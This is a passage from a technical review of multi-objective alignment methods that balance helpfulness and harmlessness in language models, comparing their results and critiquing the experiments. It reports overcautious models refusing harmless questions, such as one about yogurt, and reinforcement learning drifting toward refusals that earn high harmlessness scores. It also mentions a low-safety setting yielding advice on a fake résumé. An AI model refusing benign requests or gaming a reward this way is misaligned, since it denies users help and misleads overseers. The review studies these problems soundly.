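$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\,(R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{bad}})$$

The covariance between safety and the combined reward is negative whenever the less safe response has the higher combined reward. Suppose the two responses are $A = (0.9, 0.3)$ and $C = (0.3, 0.9)$ from earlier sections, each with probability 0.5, and the weight on helpfulness is 0.6. The combined rewards are 0.66 for $A$ and 0.54 for $C$, so the covariance is $0.25 \times 0.6 \times (-0.12) = -0.018$. A step with $\eta = 1$ raises the share of $A$ from 50% to 53% and lowers average safety from 0.600 to 0.582, as the law predicts. Further steps raise the share of $A$ until the policy almost always gives it. A developer who chose that weight might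 want this outcome, so a negative covariance does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

The law is correct for one small step, but it did not predict whole training runs well. Accuracy on a programming dataset and coverage on a summarization dataset (how much of a reference summary the model's summary reproduces) both ended lower than they started, even though their average covariances were positive. On the safety dataset, helpfulness rose even though its average covariance was slightly negative. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law describing only a single update. Another possible reason is that the derivation changes the responses to each prompt separately, whereas a network's parameters affect all prompts at once.

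### COVER raises the weight of a neglected objective

The method that Lu and Jiang propose, covariance-floor enforced reweighting (COVER), starts with a weighted sum and tracks a covariance for each objective. It compares the objective's reward with how strongly the latest update pushed each response up or down. If the running average $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises that objective's weight:

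$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \alpha\,\max\{0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m\}$$

The unnormalized weights never fall. When every objective meets its target, training continues as an ordinary weighted sum.

With an accuracy target of 0.15, COVER did no better than equal weights on MATH-500. With a target of 0.40, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached this higher target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74% of the total. This is more like following a fixed schedule than responding to feedback. Lu and Jiang did not test a constant high weight on accuracy on this dataset, so the gain may come simply from giving accuracy more weight.

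COVER also slowed a gradual decline on the programming problems. The final pass rate was 47.5% with COVER and 42.4% without it, but the answers were again less concise. COVER did not stop a sudden collapse on the summarization task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER.

They did compare COVER with other fixed weights on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. "Helpfulness" in this experiment was only a word count, with full marks at 150 words. The table shows some results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B.

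| Method | Helpfulness (length) | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Multiplier with limits | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
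| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

COVER, dynamic reward weighting and equal weights produced nearly the same model. With the smooth Chebyshev score, which had done well on mathematics, the model collapsed to one-token responses. The model trained with uneven fixed weights almost matched the MGDA model on helpfulness and conciseness, and scored 7 points higher on following instructions. So changing the weights led to much the same trade-off as changing the algorithm.

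Training with equal weights is supposed to maximize the sum of the three scores, but the uneven weights also achieved a higher sum, 2.56 compared with 2.31. Conciseness is measured against each run's own past responses, so the sums are only roughly comparable, but the uneven weights still score higher when conciseness is left out. The equal-weight run had probably not reached its optimum. The study also lists only one setting per dataset for most of the existing algorithms but several targets for COVER on MATH-500, so it does not establish how well each method would do when tuned.

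The results for dynamic reward weighting also depended on the model. This method, from Lu, Wang and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training. It had clearly beaten fixed weights with Qwen3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B it ended at 36.1% accuracy, almost the same as equal weights. On Qwen3-1.7B, equal weights were the only method that caused interference. Both experiments concern mathematics, so they are not evidence about harmlessness.

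### A safety score with no room to improve

The safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF, but its harmlessness reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for committing a crime could score as harmless. The model scored 0.999 before training and the same after training with either equal weights or COVER. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the score had little room to change. Their study therefore provides almost no evidence about safety, though it is good evidence about interference between mathematics and style rewards.

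COVER handled this saturated score badly. When nearly all responses get the same reward, the covariance is close to zero, which COVER treats as a sign of neglect. It therefore raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 70% of the total. This did no harm here because a reward that hardly varies has little influence on training. But if later prompts produced both safe and unsafe answers, harmlessness would suddenly dominate training, which could increase over-refusal.

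Comparing methods at such high scores requires a very large test. Suppose one model answers unsafely on 1 in 1,000 prompts and another on 2 in 1,000. A test would need about 23,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with harder prompts, on which models fail more often, would need far fewer.

### GAPO rescales the gradients

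Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, tested a direct trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, GAPO, corrects MGDA's tendency to favour the objective with the smaller gradient. It divides each gradient by its length raised to the power $p$, then applies MGDA to the rescaled gradients. At $p = 1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1. For the earlier gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, MGDA lowers both losses at the same rate, while GAPO with $p = 1$ lowers the capability loss 2.8 times as fast as the safety loss. This helps if a steeper gradient means that an objective has more room to improve.

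With two objectives and $p = 1$, GAPO always gives the rescaled gradients equal weight, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of length 1 is their midpoint. In the paper's appendix, the final update uses the original losses. If the experiments followed that formula, this version of GAPO was an equally weighted sum of those losses.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows its scores on that dataset's test prompts.

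| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA and Safe RLHF on all three measures. The model trained only for harmlessness had the best safety score because it refused most prompts.

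The comparison with Safe RLHF is less clear. Li and colleagues set its cost limit at zero, which Mistral-7B already met on average before training, so the method did not push the model to become safer. It should instead have made the model as helpful as possible within the limit. But GAPO produced a more helpful model that also met the limit, so the Safe RLHF run had not found the most helpful model allowed. A stricter limit or more tuning might have changed the ranking.

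To allow comparison of different weightings, a version of GAPO multiplies the rescaled gradients by the user's preferences and adds them. This version mostly gave better results than a weighted sum of the rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. GAPO's advantage over fixed weights is therefore modest and depends on how balanced a compromise the developer wants.

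The same reward and cost models scored the responses in training and in these tests. As a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO with $p = 1$ also beat Safe RLHF in this comparison, which makes the improvement more credible. They tested only one base model.

### PAMA rewards only all-round improvement

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduced PAMA, which combines advantages (one number per response for each objective) instead of computing a separate gradient for each objective. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is always the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 gets a combined advantage of 0.5, while one with 2 and $-1$ gets zero.

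With PAMA, a response therefore affects training only if it scores higher than expected on every objective. Suppose a policy samples $A$, $B = (0.55, 0.55)$ and $C$ once each, and the expected score on each objective is their average, 0.583. $A$ and $C$ each score above 0.583 on only one objective, and $B$ scores below it on both, so PAMA makes no update. A weighted sum would still push the policy toward $A$ or $C$.

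This may explain why PAMA failed to learn in the MATH-500 runs by Lu and Jiang. Because the base model solved only 2% of the problems, few responses could have been better than expected on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. On IFEval, PAMA's responses grew to the maximum length.

He and Maghsudi report much better results for PAMA in their own experiments. They rewarded GPT-2, a model with 125 million parameters, for positive sentiment and length in film reviews. Over eight random seeds, PAMA's average sentiment score was 2.32, compared with 1.62 for a fixed weighted sum, and it had the highest length score. Long, positive reviews are easy to produce, so the two objectives hardly conflict, which suits PAMA because it learns only from responses that do well on both.

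Their largest experiment trained LLaMA-2 7B for harmlessness and length, using prompts from HH-RLHF and a single random seed.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 |

He and Maghsudi conclude that PAMA optimizes both objectives effectively, but it had the lowest length reward, and no method in the table beat another on both objectives. The length reward counts characters, so PAMA's responses averaged about 440, compared with about 750 for the weighted sum. Shorter responses may be safer because they contain less. The experiment did not score helpfulness, so it cannot show whether PAMA improves the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

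### Pareto-lenient consensus tolerates temporary losses

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, take almost the opposite approach. They argue that methods that insist on improving every objective can get stuck at a poor compromise, and that one objective may have to get worse for a while before both can improve. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, reduces the penalty for doing badly on one objective if the response does well on the others. With two objectives and a negative advantage on one of them, it multiplies that advantage by

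$$m = 2\,\sigma(-a/\tau)$$

where $a$ is the advantage on the other objective, if that is positive, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks.

Suppose a response has an advantage of 1.5 on helpfulness and $-2$ on safety. With equal weights, the ordinary combined advantage is $-0.25$, so training makes the response less likely. At $\tau = 1$, the lenient rule multiplies the safety penalty by 0.36, which raises the combined advantage to $+0.39$, so training makes the response more likely. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this bias fades as training converges. But until then, the rule reduces the safety penalty most for unsafe responses that are especially helpful, and when the request is dangerous, these may do the most harm.

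They trained models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the responses. With the larger model, their method scored 5.71 on helpfulness and 9.28 on harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO, the best of the other multi-objective methods. Results for the smaller model were similar. They did not compare their method with the simplest alternative, reinforcement learning with a fixed weighted sum, so the experiment does not show whether leniency improves on it.

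The judge's scores also do not match the rewards used in training. On the harmlessness reward model, the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single objective scored 1.12, compared with 0.18 for the lenient method. Yet the judge rated the lenient method's responses as more harmless, at 9.28 against 8.71. If the judge is right, raising the reward model's score does not necessarily make a model safer. The judge also gave the 1-billion-parameter model slightly higher scores than the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the judge's helpfulness score is a poor measure of capability.

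### BFPO changes the labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), trains on pairs of responses, as DPO does, but gives each pair a target that depends on safety. Let $I = 1$ for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The target for how much the policy should favour the more helpful response is proportional to

$$\tfrac32\, I(\text{more helpful}) - \tfrac12\, I(\text{less helpful})$$

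| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 |

The policy therefore learns to prefer the less helpful response when it is the only safe one. In practice, Zhang and colleagues also shift all the targets by a constant so that pairs of unsafe responses get a nonzero target.

They prove that, without the shift, this training is equivalent to RLHF with the reward

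$$(p_{\text{safe}} + E)\,\big(p_{\text{help}} + \tfrac12\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that people would judge the response safe, $p_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that they would find it more helpful than another response from the policy, and $E$ is the policy's average safety. OpenAI's safe-completions training also multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, but BFPO adds constants first, so an unsafe response can still get a reward. If 90% of the policy's responses are safe, the most helpful unsafe response gets a reward of 1.35 and the least helpful safe one gets 0.95. BFPO therefore does not put safety strictly first, even though it favours the safe response in any pair where only one is safe.

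Zhang and colleagues report that BFPO improved the harmlessness of open models by 15% using only public data, and by 13% using 1,500 red-teaming prompts, while preserving helpfulness. It matched the safety of methods that rely heavily on human labelling, using less than a tenth of the computation. Training with DPO on a mix of helpfulness and safety data worked less well. In their example, the resulting model refused to write a piece of code but still gave a harmful answer to another prompt.

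### Is the optimizer the main lever?

The experiments suggest that the rewards, data and base model often matter more than the algorithm. Removing the clarity and conciseness rewards raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's final accuracy on MATH-500 by 17.6 percentage points, while COVER's best setting raised it by 7.7. Interference also depended heavily on the base model, appearing in 18 of 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models but only one of 10 on Qwen3-1.7B.

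Lu and Jiang offer a theory of why models differ. They give conditions under which the gradient of the combined reward is large whenever that reward is well below its maximum, so training should not get stuck at a poor solution. One condition is that the model already gives the best response a high enough probability. But a model usually gives any particular response hundreds of tokens long a tiny probability, so the guarantee would rarely apply to either model family. They also say that some of the quantities would take too much computation to calculate for modern language models. Differences in response length are a simpler explanation that fits their results.

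The 2026 paper on preference dimensional expansion argues that a dangerous prompt can limit how helpful and harmless any response to it can be at once. In that case, a better optimizer can move a model closer to the limit but not past it. A developer may gain more by adding training examples of safe, useful answers that the model rarely produces on its own, as OpenAI did before the reinforcement learning stage of its safe-completion training.

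The gains from these approaches are hard to compare. GAPO raised the share of responses rated harmless by about 4 percentage points over MGDA. BFPO's 15% improvement was measured on different safety tests and includes the effect of new training data. A fair test would train one base model with several algorithms on several datasets and tune each combination equally.

### How much the scores can hide

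Random variation between runs can be larger than the reported differences between methods. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on mathematics with equal weights, final accuracy averaged 29.9%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. A comparison based on one run of each method could easily have ranked them incorrectly. Lu and Jiang's safety results and He and Maghsudi's 7-billion-parameter results come from single runs. The error margins Tan and colleagues report describe variation between test prompts, not between training runs.

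GAPO's best model had an average harmlessness score well inside the safe range, but the cost model classified about 16% of its responses as harmful. Those responses could be anything from mildly rude remarks to usable instructions for a weapon. Small test sets also cannot rule out rare failures. Even if a model answered all 83 red-teaming prompts in the GPT-4o comparison safely, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 3.5%.

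## Can one model serve the whole trade-off curve?

The methods compared so far mostly aim for one model with one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but users may want different balances. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children, who need a very safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards of their work and mainly want useful answers.

The simplest solution is to train a separate model for each weighting. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, training 11 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails, with weights 0.1 apart, took 102 GPU hours. At the same spacing, three objectives would need 66 models and four would need 286.

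### Making each model cheaper

MODPO, or multi-objective direct preference optimization, still trains one model per weight but avoids reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, later retitled *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. It implies that

$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

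They solve this for the helpfulness reward $r_1$ and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The last term cancels, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - (1-w)\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\right]\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with a correction for safety. The developer trains the safety reward model $r_2$ once and reuses it at every weight. Suppose people find a detailed answer more helpful than a cautious one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in $r_1$, and the detailed answer scores two points lower on safety. At $w = 0.8$, the combined difference is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, so training favours the detailed answer. At $w = 0.5$, it is $-0.5$, so training favours the cautious answer, even though the detailed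 one is still labelled more helpful most of the time.

On BeaverTails, training one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours and training one RLHF model took 13.8, not counting the reward models. When public reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as RLHF's. RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads a model to refuse, which earns a high score. With human labels and with GPT-3 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO was only marginally ahead.

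### Averaging specialized models

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need only one training run per objective. The developer trains a helpfulness specialist $\theta_h$ and a harmlessness specialist $\theta_s$, then averages their parameters:

$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_h + (1-w)\,\theta_s$$

The KL penalty helps to explain why this can work. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best policies for the two separate rewards, the best policy for the weighted sum is

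$$\pi_w(y|x) \propto \pi_1(y|x)^w\,\pi_2(y|x)^{1-w}$$

Earlier sections used three responses, $A = (0.9, 0.3)$, $B = (0.55, 0.55)$ and $C = (0.3, 0.9)$. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the helpfulness specialist gives $A$ 97% of the time, the harmlessness specialist gives $C$ 97% of the time, and each gives $B$ 3% of the time. Combining the two specialists at $w = 0.5$ raises the share of $B$ to 23%, exactly the same share as direct training on the weighted sum would produce.

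Averaging parameters gives the same result in the simplified model that Fernando and colleagues analyzed, where each response's score is linear in the parameters. Deep networks are not linear, so the average is only an approximation. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that merging parameters can fail to reach Pareto-optimal policies, even with the usual KL penalty. Multi-objective decoding instead mixes the specialists' predictions for each next token. This is closer to the formula, but every specialist has to run for every token.

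Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that soups made by averaging the weights of DPO specialists reached the highest score on each objective. However, the soups' compromises between objectives were worse than those of a single model trained on many weightings, because each specialist had been trained on only one objective and did poorly on the other.

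### Giving the model the weights as input

Panacea builds the user's weights into an adapter. It changes each of the network's weight matrices from $W_0$ to

$$W_0 + U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k,\; c\,w,\; c\,(1-w))\,V^\top$$

Zhong and colleagues train $U$, $V$, the shared values $\sigma_i$ and the scale $c$. At each step, they draw a random $w$ and train on the matching weighted sum. The last two diagonal entries control how strongly the adapter applies what it has learned about helpfulness and harmlessness.

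With RLHF on BeaverTails, Panacea had a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for rewarded soups. With DPO, the figures were almost equal, at 0.322 and 0.319 on a different scale. Panacea also beat 11 separately trained models. Since each of those was trained for only one weight, this suggests that their training stopped short of the best result. Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole front, but they assume that the adapter can represent the best policy for every weight.

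Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, writes the objective weights into the prompt. The model produces two responses, reward models score them, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. On HH-RLHF, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of every alternative except the soups of DPO specialists. The trained model can answer users without merging or a second model.

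The setting controls individual responses less well than the average. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* found that MO-ODPO's rewards under different weights overlapped heavily. Its own method also trains the model to make a response more likely under the weights that produced it than under randomly chosen ones. This roughly halved the spread of rewards at a given setting on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.62 to 0.29, but reduced it only from 0.57 to 0.52 on HH-RLHF.

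*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which also puts the weights in the prompt but adds a second training goal of keeping the average rewards numerically close to the weights. MGDA balances this goal against the weighted sum. MOC compares advantages rather than full gradients, which saved enough computation to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

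On HH-RLHF, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.2, compared with 8.9 for rewarded soups and 9.0 for separate models. The separate models covered only five weights, while MOC was tested at 11, which favours MOC because extra points can raise hypervolume but not lower it. The goal of keeping scores close to the user's settings is also questionable for safety. If a user sets harmlessness to 0.2 and the model scores 0.9, this goal pushes harmlessness down even if helpfulness does not improve.

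### Which weights to practise on

A single model has to learn from a sample of weightings, and a poor sample can make the weight setting useless. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights on HH-RLHF, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On a summarization task, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model respond nearly the same way at every setting.

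*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, which adjusts the sample of preference weights during training. Each prompt starts with an instruction that gives the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". An adversary shifts the sampling toward the weights where the model's weighted score is lowest. The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. Bone Soups trains its specialists on uneven mixtures of both objectives, and Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model on prompts that state target rewards.

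| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 11 | 101.9 | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.98 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 1.12 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.83 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.77 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO scored best and used the least compute, partly because it passed through the data only once. Panacea did worse than rewarded soups here, the reverse of what Zhong and colleagues found. The MAESTRO researchers had to write their own version of Panacea, which may explain the difference.

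The adversary selects weights where the model scores low, but a low score does not always mean poor training. In the three-response example, the best possible weighted score is 0.9 at either extreme but only 0.6 at $w = 0.5$. The adversary would therefore favour balanced weights even if the model already achieved the best possible score there.

### Good fronts with poor controls

Hypervolume depends only on which score pairs a model can produce, not on which setting produces them. Suppose a model gives $A$ at $w = 1$, an even mixture of $A$ and $C$ at $w = 0.5$, and $C$ at $w = 0$. If a programming error reversed the control, a user who asked for maximum harmlessness would get $A$, but the hypervolume would stay the same.

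The inner product in the table detects this error. It multiplies each score by the weight the user requested, adds the results and averages over all settings. The correct model gets 0.8 and the reversed one gets 0.4. But a model that gives the even mixture at every setting gets 0.6, so a fairly high inner product does not prove that the control works. On summarization, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods scored but the highest inner product.

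He and colleagues also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if raising a weight always moves the average result in the right direction. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than separate models (9.26 against 9.05) but a lower rank correlation (0.91 against 1.00). However, a model can have a rank correlation of 1 while barely changing its behaviour.

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) identifies two causes of poor control on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. One is an optimization gap, in which conflicting gradients fragment the model's behaviour across settings. For the same question, one setting may push the model toward a full answer and another toward a refusal. The other is a geometric gap, in which weighted sums miss non-convex regions of the front. Fixing only one gap was not enough, so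 the paper tests meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, together with a different way of combining the scores.

A policy that can mix its responses freely has a convex front, so the geometric gap may arise because a single network has limited capacity to represent the best policy for every weight. Unfinished training can leave similar gaps.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply the user's weights when it answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ responses, reward models score them, and the user sees the one with the highest weighted score. Changing the user's weights requires no training, but every answer takes $n$ times as much computation to generate.

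Zhou and colleagues tried best-of-$n$ sampling with 64 and 128 responses per prompt, but MODPO produced a better front on safety. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of only about $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original model, so matching the divergence of about 15 that some of their trained models reached would take nearly nine million responses per prompt. *PARM* (2025) avoids generating so many responses by using a reward model that takes the user's weights as input and guides a frozen language model as it writes.

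The original model also has to produce suitable candidates. If it gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ equally often, ten samples include $B$ 98% of the time, and a Chebyshev score can then select it. If earlier training has made the model give $C$ almost every time, the samples contain few alternatives. Inference-aware alignment addresses this by accounting for the later selection step during training.

### Who should set the weight?

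Letting users lower the harmlessness weight is most justified when the default is too cautious. In the MAESTRO experiments on HH-RLHF, models with a high harmlessness weight refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. Such refusals deny users useful help without making anyone safer.

Dangerous answers often harm people other than the user, and someone planning harm has the most reason to lower the safety weight. When Li and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness alone in their GAPO experiments, a cost model rated only 39% of its responses harmless. An adjustable model trained over the full range of weights learns similar behaviour at its least cautious setting. Anyone can choose that setting if the model's parameters become public, and if the setting is ordinary text in the prompt, users may be able to type it unless the developer blocks this.

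Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, have a stronger case for access to a wide range of weights than anonymous users do. A laboratory supplier, for example, can check who its customers are and take responsibility for the setting it chooses. The developer could let deployers set the range and let users adjust the weight within it.

But restricting the range of weights does not guarantee a level of safety. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide outcomes without guaranteeing them. They asked two models, both with a harmlessness weight of 0.2, how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank. The model trained with MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while a model trained with reinforcement learning suggested a fake résumé with invented skills.

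A firmer approach is to set a minimum $b$ that the model must meet at every setting:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[w\,h(\theta,w) + (1-w)\,s(\theta,w)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\theta,w) \geq b \;\text{ for every } w$$

Each setting then needs its own multiplier $\lambda(w)$, which raises the weight on safety from $1-w$ to $1-w+\lambda(w)$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the multiplier is zero at $w = 0.5$, about 0.07 at $w = 0.6$ and 0.87 at $w = 1$. From $w = 0.6$ upward, the average scores stay at about (0.68, 0.50), so raising $w$ further has almost no effect.

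This minimum applies to average safety, and the policy still gives $A$ more than half the time at those settings. If every response must score at least 0.5 on safety, the model can never give $A$. The choice between $B$ and $C$ then depends on the user's weight, and $B$ has the higher weighted sum when $w$ is above 0.58.

A fixed minimum can also impose the developer's mistakes at every setting. The harmlessness reward model in the HH-RLHF experiments gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, while another reward model, not used in training, penalized those refusals. A strict minimum based on the faulty scores could force the model to refuse the yogurt question whatever setting the user chose. The developer could reduce this risk by applying the minimum only to severe harm, which PKU-SafeRLHF labels separately, and leaving milder risks to the adjustable weight. A chemist could then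 turn off unnecessary warnings but still couldn't get instructions for a weapon.
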